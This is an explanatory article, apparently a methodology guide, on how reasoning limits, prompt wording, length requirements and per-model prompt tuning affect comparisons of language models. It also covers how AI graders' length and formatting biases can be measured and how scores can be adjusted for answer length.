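A model that reasons briefly may have reasoned better, or it may have stopped sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (August 2026), Carlon, Ginis and Algaba separated these possibilities by comparing answers after the same amount of reasoning. They stopped any model that was still reasoning at that point and took its leading answer, and they kept the answer of any model that had already finished. The main tests used 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions on a range of subjects, all multiple-choice.

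When a prompt asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it a token limit, its reasoning typically became 12–17% shorter, but the size of the limit had little effect. On the science questions, raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Accuracy after equal amounts of reasoning changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, with no consistent pattern.

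A different instruction told the model to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. On the broader set of questions, this raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, so the unfinished reasoning seems to have improved too. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could be due to chance.

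Carlon and colleagues also tested the effort settings of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Answers from finished low- or medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort runs stopped at the same length. That comparison favours lower effort because the cutoff is the point where the lower-effort run finishes. At a fixed 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had finished while the high-effort runs were still going. High effort could be more accurate when allowed to finish.

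The ranking of models or settings can therefore depend on the limit. With a tight token limit, an evaluation partly measures how quickly each model settles on an answer. That is a fair test for a product that has to respond in two seconds, but a poor way to find out what a model can do with enough time.

### Choosing and testing a maximum

In these studies, a mild request for brevity seems fairly safe on questions with short answers, though Le Jeune and colleagues' results are an exception. Very tight limits often lower performance, especially when they cut into reasoning the model can't do elsewhere. Limits sometimes raise performance too, but the large gain in Hakim's study comes from selected problems, and the clearest gain in Carlon and colleagues' study comes from a tight deadline. Most of the evidence concerns older or smaller models, so we can't use it to predict the effect on a current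 one.

Even a reliable gain on such questions wouldn't carry over to tasks that need a complete answer. A model can still reach the right number with shorter reasoning, but a 50-word hospital plan for a power cut can't cover 20 preparations, however well the model reasons.

An evaluator who needs a maximum should test each model with and without it on a random sample of questions and on a separate set of hard ones. Another run with a reworded prompt and no limit shows how much scores change for reasons unrelated to length. The evaluator should also record the length of each answer and, where the developer reports it, the length of the reasoning. If the limit shortens both and the score falls, the cause may be weaker reasoning as well as missing detail, and allowing a longer final answer might recover only part of the loss.

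## Choosing prompts for several models

A pilot shows how length affects each model's score, but the evaluator still has to decide which prompt each model gets in the final comparison. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because which model wins can depend on the length the prompt asks for.

Model X is the one from the earlier hospital example. It meets 12 of the 20 criteria in 300 words with the bare prompt, and 17 in 900 words when the prompt sets a 900-word minimum. Model Y writes 900 words and meets 15 criteria with either prompt.

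### Four policies and one example

| Policy | Same for every model | Can differ | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all | The wording | Answer length, and how well the prompt suits each model | Bare prompt: Y wins, 15 to 12. Minimum: X wins, 17 to 15 | Which model does better when people ask in exactly this way? |
| Best prompt found for each | The effort spent looking for it | Wording and length | X wins, 17 to 15 | Which model can do more for someone who tunes the prompt? |
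| Several prompts, averaged | The set of prompts | How each model responds to each prompt | Y wins, 15 to 14.5 | Which model does better across people who ask in different ways? |
| Matched length | The number of words in the answer | The wording needed to get that length | At 900 words, X wins, 17 to 15 | Which model fits more required content into an answer of this size? |

Y is better for hospital managers who type only the question, and X is better for those who ask for 900 words. The aim of the comparison therefore largely determines which length policy an evaluator should choose.

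The average depends on the mix of prompts. With one of each, Y averages half a criterion more than X, but X moves ahead once more than 60% of the prompts set the minimum. If nine in ten managers would ask the bare question, that prompt should get 90% of the weight.

Matching length gives the same result as the 900-word minimum here only because both models happened to write 900 words. If Y had written 1,500, the answers would have differed in length despite the same instruction. The example also doesn't show which model would score higher at 300 words, because nobody has asked Y for an answer of that length. Y might meet 13 criteria and beat X, or meet 8 and lose.

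### One prompt for every model

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, supports using a common set-up to compare models, and its own evaluations use consistent, documented settings. Agents run inside a scaffold, the software that supplies their prompts and tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test and makes direct comparisons difficult. To find out what the best models can do, however, it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, which makes the results somewhat less comparable.

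A common prompt also takes little work to prepare and is easy for others to repeat, but it may suit the model it was developed on. An evaluator who drafts a prompt while reading X's answers will fix any wording that confuses X, but may never notice if other wording confuses Y.

TietAI, the company behind the medical system in *MDIA*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept its prompts. The system's score on HealthBench Professional fell from 0.610 to 0.594. The newer model wrote more tersely, with answers 35% shorter in cardiology, and the company partly blames prompts it had tuned to the older model's style. The drop may be chance, since it is smaller than the uncertainty in either score (about 0.022), but a buyer who relied on this test alone would have kept the older model.

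The evaluator can reduce this risk by drafting the prompt on a model outside the comparison, or by trying each draft on all the models being compared. The evaluator can then run a second wording to check whether the result depends on the first.

The company hosting a model can also affect the length of its answers. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the token limit, while others had lower limits than they advertised. An evaluator who runs one model through its developer's own service and another through one of these hosts may conclude that the second model gives brief or incomplete answers, when in fact the host cut them short.

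### The best prompt for each model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that a company choosing a model should tune the prompt for each candidate before comparing them. Companies usually tune the prompt after they have picked a model, so a test with one fixed prompt may not show how well the model will perform in use.

They tuned instructions for five models on eight tasks, including maths problems, database queries and customer support. They compared the models' rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau averaged 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On one set of maths problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

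These results don't show that tuning reveals the models' true ranking. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the tuning, so some of the changes may be due to chance, and models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. The ranking barely changed on a task where the models sorted requests into three types, which they already did well before tuning. All five models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

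The main objection to tailored prompts is that they reward whoever puts the most effort into tuning. Suppose Y's developer spends a week on the hospital question and finds that Y meets 18 criteria when asked for a department-by-department plan. Y now leads X by 18 to 17, but nobody has tried that prompt on X.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much a developer could gain this way. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. A model given its best prompts could rise from fifth place to third when the others kept their default prompts. When the others got their worst prompts, any of the six could come first.

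In one study, most of the published scores checked were above the median for the prompts tried. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result, and notes that it needn't be deliberate. A developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. The models were small and don't write answers, so the effect may be a different size for chatbots, but chatbot developers have the same temptation to report the prompt that gives the best score.

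#### Equal tuning budgets

An equal tuning budget gives every model the same chance to improve. The simplest way to do this is for the evaluator to try the same list of candidate prompts on every model, using the same tuning questions and the same number of runs. In the example, the list would include the department-by-department prompt, so the evaluator would try it on X too.

If an AI model writes the candidate prompts, the lists will differ between the models being tested, but the procedure can be the same for all of them. Sadjoli and colleagues gave each model eight rounds of three tuning steps, with five examples per step, and kept a new instruction only if it did better on a separate set of up to 100 examples. But GPT-4o suggested all the changes, and its suggestions may suit some models better than others. Sadjoli and colleagues had to keep the five models anonymous, so readers can't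 check whether a model related to GPT-4o benefited.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to give each model the same number of attempts or the same budget. Ten attempts may cost far more with a model that reasons at length, so an equal budget gives that model fewer attempts. For length requirements, an equal number of attempts is usually practical because there are few prompts to try, perhaps the bare prompt, a request for detail and two minimum lengths.

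#### Held-out items and frozen prompts

Luck still affects scores when models have equal budgets. Suppose ten prompts are equally good for a model, and chance shifts each prompt's measured average independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The prompt that scores highest will appear, on average, about 4.6 points better than it is. With only two prompts, the exaggeration is about 1.7 points. A model with more attempts therefore gains an advantage even if none of the prompts helps.

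The remedy is to choose each model's prompt on the tuning questions and score the model on held-out questions that played no part in the choice. This removes the 4.6 points that came from luck. A model can still improve for real because more prompts were tried on it, so the evaluator also needs to try the same number of prompts for each model.

The tuning set also has to be large enough. *MDIA* describes a prompt rule for requests that contain little information. TietAI adopted the rule because it seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases, but on all 525 cases the score fell by 2.5 points under one AI grader and 2.7 under another. With 50 cases, each score was uncertain by about 7 points, so the early gain could easily have been due to chance.

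Before running the held-out items, the evaluator should save a dated copy of the exact prompt for each model, along with the rule for choosing the winner. Publishing this record, or giving it to a colleague, makes it harder to switch to a more flattering prompt later. If someone then finds a real fault, such as a missing attachment, the evaluator can fix it for every model and report both sets of results.

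The record should include the grader's prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4o's rank among four models on a question-answering task varied between first and third across five wordings of that prompt.

### Several prompts for every model

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues made the case for using many prompts in *State of What Art?* (2024), before current models were released. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 175 paraphrases of the instruction for a typical task. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one version of the Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised another's by 46. They concluded that results from a single instruction are very weak evidence of how models compare.

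They recommend a different summary for each purpose. A developer building one application should compare each model's best prompt, checked on new samples. Someone describing a model in general should report its average. For a product in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

combined score = best score × (1 − (best score − average score))

X's best score is 0.85 and its average is 0.725, which gives a combined score of 0.744. Y's best and average scores are both 0.75, so its combined score is also 0.75. Y scores slightly higher overall because its performance doesn't depend on how the user asks.

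An average can hide how much a model's scores vary between prompts. On a rhyming task, one of the models in the 2024 study scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged only 0.17. Anyone getting 0.17 from that model would soon have changed the prompt. Evaluators should therefore report the spread of scores as well as the average. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses the standard deviation of each model's scores across prompts, along with the average correlation between the rankings that different prompts produce. With only a few prompts, printing every score is clearer.

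Paraphrases of a prompt are meant to describe the same task, so averaging results over them removes the effect of arbitrary wording. Adding "Write at least 900 words" to a question changes the task, so averaging results with and without that requirement makes sense only if the weights reflect how often people ask each way.

A better design keeps the length requirements separate and uses two or three wordings of each. Testing two models on 100 questions, with no length requirement and with a 900-word minimum, takes 2,400 answers if each condition has two wordings and each prompt is run three times. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can pick a wording at random for each question, as Mizrahi and colleagues did when they estimated averages for OpenAI's models. This gives a fair estimate of the average but less information about any single wording.

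### How often prompts change the ranking

Recent work still finds that rankings depend on prompts, although the effect varies with the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or personas, or by paraphrasing. A single change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. On multiple-choice tests, the most damaging typos and other word-level changes lowered models' scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points on average.

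Paraphrases, the changes most like an evaluator's rewording of an instruction, lowered scores much less. Claude Opus 4.5 and most of the open models lost less than 1 point. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but it ran with minimal reasoning. These figures come from single runs of the worst change in each group, so chance probably inflates them.

Prompts may matter less when models reason. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), asking models to reason step by step raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and automatically tuning the prompts after that added only 0.1 points. Epoch AI tested a reasoning model on 198 science questions with different prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. But on a coding benchmark for agents, changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5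 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Rewording a prompt may have little effect on a current reasoning model that picks an answer from a list. The prompt has more influence when the model writes an open-ended plan, because the model also has to decide what to include and how much to write. Sadjoli and colleagues found that tuning prompts helped more on complex and open-ended tasks, though they tested older models.

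These findings concern prompts in general, and there is much less evidence that wording about length changes which model scores higher. Zhan and colleagues' rewordings changed how models ranked on compliance, not on completeness. Zhao and colleagues' clinical pilot included only two models, and Hakim's brevity test used problems chosen because large models had done badly on them.

In *MDIA*, a length cap reduced one system's average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. According to the paper's tables, the system's score rose from 0.617 to 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and fell from 0.677 to 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both changes are within the margin of error. The prompt that added the cap also told the system which details it must never cut. Because the test covered only one system, it can't show whether a cap would change a ranking.

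None of these studies gave several models a minimum length and checked whether the models' ranking on completeness changed. X and Y show how it could change, but an evaluator will need to run a pilot to find out whether it does for the models being compared.

### Matching the length of the answers

Models can write answers of very different lengths on the same test. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) estimates that on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Evaluators can adjust the scores for length afterwards with a formula, or they can match lengths beforehand by choosing prompts that lead the models to write answers of similar length.

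A shared instruction often won't achieve this, because models follow word counts differently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, solved the problem by changing the target as they went along. They wanted AI models to write messages as short as those of human debaters, but some models kept overshooting and others undershooting. Each day, they gave each model a new target:

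next target = (goal − share completed × average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

If the goal is 900 words and a model has averaged 1,000 over the first 40% of its answers, its next target is (900 − 400) ÷ 0.6, or about 833 words. In the persuasion study, the goal was 51 words and the models averaged 55. An evaluator who uses this method should shuffle the questions first, so that a corrected target doesn't apply mostly to one topic.

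This matches the average length but lets individual answers vary, which is usually an advantage. A good model may write 1,400 words on a hard question and 400 on an easy one, and requiring 900 for both would prevent it from fitting length to difficulty, which is a useful skill.

Matching lengths also penalizes a model that can give a complete answer in fewer words. Suppose a third model, Z, meets 17 criteria in 400 words. At 900 words it may still meet 17, so it ties with X and loses its main advantage, brevity. The extra 500 words might also introduce errors that lower its score.

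One reply is that matching lengths measures only what each model can do with the same space, and should never be the only result. Another is to match at several lengths. At 400 words, Z would probably beat X clearly, since X met only 12 criteria in 300 words. A shared maximum restricts Z less than a shared target, because Z can stop when it has finished, but it won't equalize the lengths if X also stops early.

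Hackenburg and colleagues used matching to find out why AI had an advantage, and they also reported the comparison without it. Other evaluators could sensibly do the same, using matching to explain a difference between X and Y without treating it as the standard for every comparison.

### Comparisons with people

When an evaluation compares models with people, the instructions given to the people matter as much as the models' prompts. A doctor or debater may know far more than fits in a quick reply, and long answers take more effort for people than for models. Typing a 900-word plan at 40 words a minute takes more than 22 minutes, not counting time to think.

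On HealthBench Professional, doctors' answers scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. The article mentions no length instruction for either the doctors or the models, so it's unclear whether both had the same one.

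This matters because a doctor with unlimited time still has to decide how much to write. A doctor answering a colleague may give the diagnosis and the next step, and leave out background that the rubric rewards. If the doctors wrote that way, some of the 4.4-point gap between them and the basic GPT-5.4 could reflect different ideas of what a full answer is. The gap could also reflect differences in knowledge or in care in checking sources, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

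The original HealthBench has a similar problem, since completeness is one of its five grading categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI also ran tests in which doctors could improve answers from older models. Length is probably less of a problem in those tests, because the doctors start with the model's text. But the tests measure what a doctor adds to a model's answer, not how doctors and models compare.

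In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, either an AI model or a person tried to change participants' minds about a British policy issue in a text conversation. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

The paper's main text mentions no word limit for the debaters, but they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which made long messages difficult. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, whereas in 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or questions than on facts.

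Without a length limit, AI shifted people's views by 4.1 percentage points more than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. When AI had to write messages of about human length at human speed, the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Shorter messages also contained fewer checkable claims: the number per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 under the restriction. Across the studies, the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words was. Coaching lengthened the debaters' messages by 19% and increased their claims by 54%, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Even after coaching, they wrote only 59 words per message.

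The unrestricted result is the right one for a campaign deciding whether to use chatbots, because a chatbot in real use won't be slowed to a human's pace. The restricted result is better evidence about whether AI argues more skilfully with the same time and space. The study also found that AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but that experiment had no version with matched length.

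Evaluators who collect their own human answers should give people the same written task as the models, including any length requirement. If the models get a 900-word minimum, at least some of the people should get it too. Evaluators should also record how many words each person wrote and how long it took. Paying people by the hour instead of by the answer removes one reason to be brief.

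## Keeping graders from rewarding length itself

A longer answer can score higher because it contains more of what the question asked for, or because the grader is biased toward length. An evaluator who measures completeness has to remove that bias while still crediting long answers for their extra content.

Hu, Song and colleagues make a similar division for pairwise comparisons in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split a model's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. Information mass differs slightly from completeness because an answer can contain a lot of information that the task didn't call for.

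### Changing the length but not the content

In a padding test, an AI model adds redundant sentences to an answer, and the grader scores both versions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a usable prompt for this. The model must make the text about 50% longer and may repeat or elaborate on existing points, but it may not add new facts. A person should still check the results, because an elaboration can add content by accident. If "keep the vaccines cold" becomes "keep the vaccines cold, for instance in a box with ice packs", the padded answer may meet a criterion that the original missed.

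In a condensing test, an editor cuts a 900-word answer to 500 words but keeps everything the rubric gives credit for, so the score should stay the same. This takes more work than padding because the editor has to check the answer against the rubric while cutting.

The evaluator can also compare models that naturally write at different lengths but cover the same material. The texts are then realistic, but someone has to confirm that their content matches.

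Graders sometimes change their minds when they see the same text twice, so a padding test needs a baseline. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract it:

excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change when the grader repeats the original task

Suppose the grader gives 1,000 verdicts by checking 20 criteria in each of 50 hospital answers. If padding changes 50 verdicts and repetition changes 30, the excess is 2 percentage points. If most of the 50 changes went from "not met" to "met", the grader is giving credit for padding. The evaluator should calculate these figures separately for each model's answers, because a bias that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect the ranking.

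### Which answer gets the padding

In a pairwise test for length bias, the result depends on which answer the evaluator pads. CALM, a set of bias tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), pads only the worse answer. This catches a grader that rewards length, because it will switch to the worse answer. But a grader that penalizes padding will choose the better answer even more often, so it will look accurate.

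Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded each answer in turn, on 500 maths and science questions, and told the graders to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored padded answers, but all five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized them. When the padding was on the better answer, each of the five had an excess of more than 5 points, even at the low end of its 95% interval. An evaluator who assumes that AI graders favor long answers, as many older studies found, could correct for length in the wrong direction.

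It's debatable whether this counts as a fault. Both answers to each question were meant to be correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, an advantage that padding may have destroyed. In a test of completeness, though, the same reaction would be a mistake, since padding doesn't make an answer less complete.

A padding test also can't show whether a grader notices missing content, so Soumik (2026) added a second set of pairs in *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length.

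For the expanded pairs, Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. On the cut pairs, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Good results on the cut pairs don't prove much by themselves, because a grader that only counted words would also choose the complete answer. They are more informative alongside results on the padded pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the longer answer 96% of the time when it contained more, but not when it was only padded, so it can't have been rewarding length alone. With 50 pairs, however, its −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a margin of two. The large positive scores are stronger evidence, though all five graders are now old.

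### How length and score can correlate without a length bonus

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* compared models that naturally write at different lengths. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three reasoning settings, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times against a rubric.

The graders do not appear to have rewarded length itself, even though length and score had median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Luna's answers scored 0.868 at about 230 characters, and Sonnet's scored 0.875 at about 520. If length alone had raised scores, Sonnet should have scored well above Luna.

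Made-up scores for a single question show how both results can hold:

| Answer | Terse model: characters | Terse model: score | Wordy model: characters | Wordy model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least complete | 200 | 70% | 460 | 71% |
| Middle | 230 | 80% | 520 | 81% |
| Most complete | 260 | 90% | 580 | 91% |
| Average | 230 | 80% | 520 | 81% |

Each model's longer answers cover more of the rubric, so they score higher. The wordier model uses more than twice as many characters as the other to cover about the same content. Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.71, although the two models' averages are only one point apart. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of twenty.

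In the actual study, the wordy model's lead was similarly small, at 0.7 percentage points. The paper concludes that the graders rewarded answers for the criteria they covered. Other results support this. At high reasoning effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538. Luna's scores also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, while its answers stayed about the same length.

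Still, equal scores rule out a length bonus only if the two models covered the same amount, and no human marker checked that. If Sonnet covered a little less and the graders gave its longer answers a small bonus, the averages would look the same. A stronger test would have been to pad Luna's answers to 520 characters and grade them again. The answers were also far shorter than a 900-word plan, so the test could have missed a bias that appears only in long texts.

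### Evidence that length sways graders

*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses cases in which AI graders and people disagreed to find features that sway the graders. It then changes features of answers on which both had agreed and measures how often the grader's choice reverses. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the November 2026 preprint drew on 1,830 disagreements from five datasets. Changing the length of answers reversed GPT-4o's choice in 36.6% of tests, and rewriting them as comprehensive lists did so in 39.4%.

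Chance is unlikely to explain much of this, since GPT-4o changed fewer than 5% of its verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues sent it the same prompts twice. But a reversal rate doesn't show whether the grader prefers long or short answers. If about as many reversals favored long answers as short ones, GPT-4o could reverse a third of its choices and still show almost no overall preference, as in Soumik's test.

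To measure the direction, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, use this formula:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

In their study, the right answer is the one that people preferred. A positive result means that the grader leans towards longer answers, and a negative one that it leans towards shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports both accuracies for five reward models, which give each answer a single score and are mostly used in training. The task was to choose the correct solution to school maths problems:

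| Reward model | Longer answer right | Shorter answer right | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 49.5% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 75.2% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 79.3% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 84.9% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 81.2% | −25.0 |

Four of the five lean towards shorter solutions. However, a grader with almost no length bias can still be inaccurate. After the researchers' correction, DeBERTa's length bias was only 0.8 points, but its accuracy was about 46% in both cases, slightly worse than chance.

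The formula is less conclusive when the answers also differ in content, because the questions on which the shorter answer is right may be harder. Zou and colleagues applied it to one such difference, informativeness, which is how much explanation, fact and context an answer adds to a minimal reply. Their graders judged answers to questions about images, and on one benchmark GPT-4o was 59.0 points more accurate when the more informative answer was right. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the gap was still 44.6 points. For three other models it was between 34 and 40.

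In one example, a grader compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. It chose the answer that gave a false name over the one that correctly said the name wasn't visible, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly. A grader can therefore reward false detail, and matching the answers' lengths won't prevent this. These graders are older models, and the problem may be smaller when a rubric gives the correct detail.

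### Whether the direction depends on the task

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 favoured longer answers to long-form questions than people did. On the maths problems above, most of the reward models favoured shorter answers. This difference is plausible because readers often want detail in an explanation, while a maths solution needs only enough steps to reach the answer.

But these studies used different graders as well as different tasks, so they can't show that the task caused the difference. Showing that would require using the same graders and padding method on both kinds of question. *Justice or Prejudice?* also reports that graders are easier to sway when two answers are close in quality, which is common when an evaluator compares leading models. A grader's bias on someone else's benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its bias in a new comparison, so the evaluator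 should run the padding test on answers from that comparison.

### Specific criteria or an overall preference

The August 2026 rubric study removed parts of the rubric for 12 questions to test what a grader needs. It measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when all graders give each answer the same score and near 0 when scores depend on who did the grading. Agreement was about the same with the full rubric (0.880) as with the official answer but no criteria or score levels (0.888). When the official answer was also removed, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percentage points.

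The graders needed to know what a right answer contains. They can check an exam answer against the exam board's official one, but nobody publishes an official answer to how a hospital should prepare for a power cut. For questions like that, graders have to rely on the list of criteria. A specific criterion such as "says how to keep vaccines cold" leaves them much less room to reward length than a vague one such as "covers medicines well".

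A rubric didn't help distinguish the six configurations' essays, which scored within 0.04 of each other with or without one. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart.

Specific criteria mainly require an expert's time, and the grading itself is fairly cheap. For two models, 100 questions and three runs, checking 20 criteria one at a time takes 12,000 requests. Comparing the same answers in pairs, in both orders, takes 600. The graders from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues used cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 pairwise judgments. At those rates, checking the criteria would cost about $4 to $87 and comparing the pairs less than $5, though 900-word answers would cost more to grade.

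A more capable grader may not be worth its price. In the rubric study, leading models gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones, and the most expensive pair of models agreed slightly less than the cheapest pair. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, are cheaper still, at $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000 judgments. Only three of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a bias against padding on the better answer, but all eight were biased by answer order, so each pair of answers needs judging in both orders.

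An overall preference is still useful as a second measure because a rubric can miss what makes an answer bad, as the study of models trained on rubrics showed. Collecting overall preferences on 50 pairs costs very little and may reveal answers that meet many criteria but that nobody would want to read.

### Penalties for errors and padding

If a rubric awards points but never deducts them, wrong guesses don't lower a model's score, and a long answer has room for more guesses. Deducting points for errors fixes this, but someone has to find the errors. A rubric can list a few likely ones, such as advice to run a generator indoors, with little extra work. Checking every claim catches more errors, but takes longer for longer answers.

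A padding penalty is harder to justify when the prompt sets a minimum length. If the minimum is 900 words, a model that can cover everything in 500 has to pad its answer, and the evaluator would be penalizing it for following instructions. The penalty could also count padding twice if the grader already marks padded answers down. It is better to leave the completeness score unchanged and record padding as a separate figure, which requires one more judgment per answer.

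### What the grader should know about the requested length

Evaluators often give the grader the full prompt, including instructions such as "Write at least 900 words." The grader may then mark down a 600-word answer for its length as well as for the content it lacks. When the score is meant to measure completeness, the grader should get the question without the length requirement, and a program should check the word count.

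When length is part of the task, as with a one-page briefing, the grader may need to know the limit to judge whether the writer chose the right content for the space, but the program should still do the counting. Telling the grader to ignore length is also easy, but results from Lukassen and colleagues show that it isn't enough.

None of these studies compared graders that knew the requested length with graders that didn't. An evaluator can make this comparison by grading 100 answers both ways, which takes 2,000 extra requests with a 20-criterion rubric.

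### Cutting answers to a common length

Cutting every answer at 900 words is easy and stops the grader from rewarding anything after that point. But as with MA-Bench's limit, the cut removes whatever content comes last. It is also fair only if the prompt includes the limit, which changes the task for every model.

An AI model can instead rewrite all the answers to a similar length. That takes an extra request per answer, plus a check that the rewriting hasn't added or dropped anything. It also doesn't remove other effects of presentation. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers to appeal to graders' biases, such as a preference for novelty. The error rates of seven small graders rose by 6.9 points on average, and the researchers report that added length wasn't the cause.

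Another option is to compare only pairs of answers with similar lengths, but this discards data and may leave an unusual set of questions. The choice of method can change a conclusion. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), graders disagreed about one leaderboard claim, and the disagreement persisted among answers of similar length but not after a statistical adjustment for length.

### Checking the grader against people

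Human graders can show whether readers share an AI grader's preference. Soumik gave two people 30 pairs of answers, each pair presenting the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings and lists. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five AI graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Long answers often have more formatting, so some apparent length bias may be a bias toward formatting. Removing the formatting before grading is a simple precaution, unless layout is part of the task.

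Thirty pairs and two people are enough to reveal a gap that large, but not a small one. A random sample also wastes effort, because in most answers length and completeness go together. The evaluator should deliberately include short answers that seem complete and long ones that seem incomplete, because a length bias would show in those.

The human graders should mark the same criteria as the AI grader, without seeing its verdicts or the models' names. People can favour long answers too, but they have less opportunity to do so when asked whether an answer mentions cold storage than when asked which answer is better. If marking a 900-word answer takes 15 minutes, two people who each mark the same 100 answers need 50 hours in total.

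The evaluator can then count how often the AI grader gave credit for criteria that people marked as not met. If that happened in 4% of cases for short answers and 12% for long ones, the grader is too lenient with long answers. Rewording the criteria behind most of the errors may fix this, but the evaluator then has to regrade every model's answers and check the new verdicts on answers that weren't used in the rewording.

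## Adjusting scores for length and reporting the result

One model's answers may be three times as long as another's, even when the grader gives no credit for padding. An evaluator can correct the scores with a formula, set the length in the prompt, or show how the score changes with length. These formulas are already common in medical tests, and the choice of formula can determine which model ranks first.

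### OpenAI's fixed penalty

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores, which run from 0 to 100, for the length of the final answer. An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 English words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them at the same rate:

adjusted score = score − rate × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The rate per 500 characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. GPT-5.1's HealthBench answers averaged 4,222 characters, which is 4.44 blocks of 500 over the neutral point. Its score therefore falls by 4.44 × 2.99, or 13.3 points, from 64.2 to 50.9.

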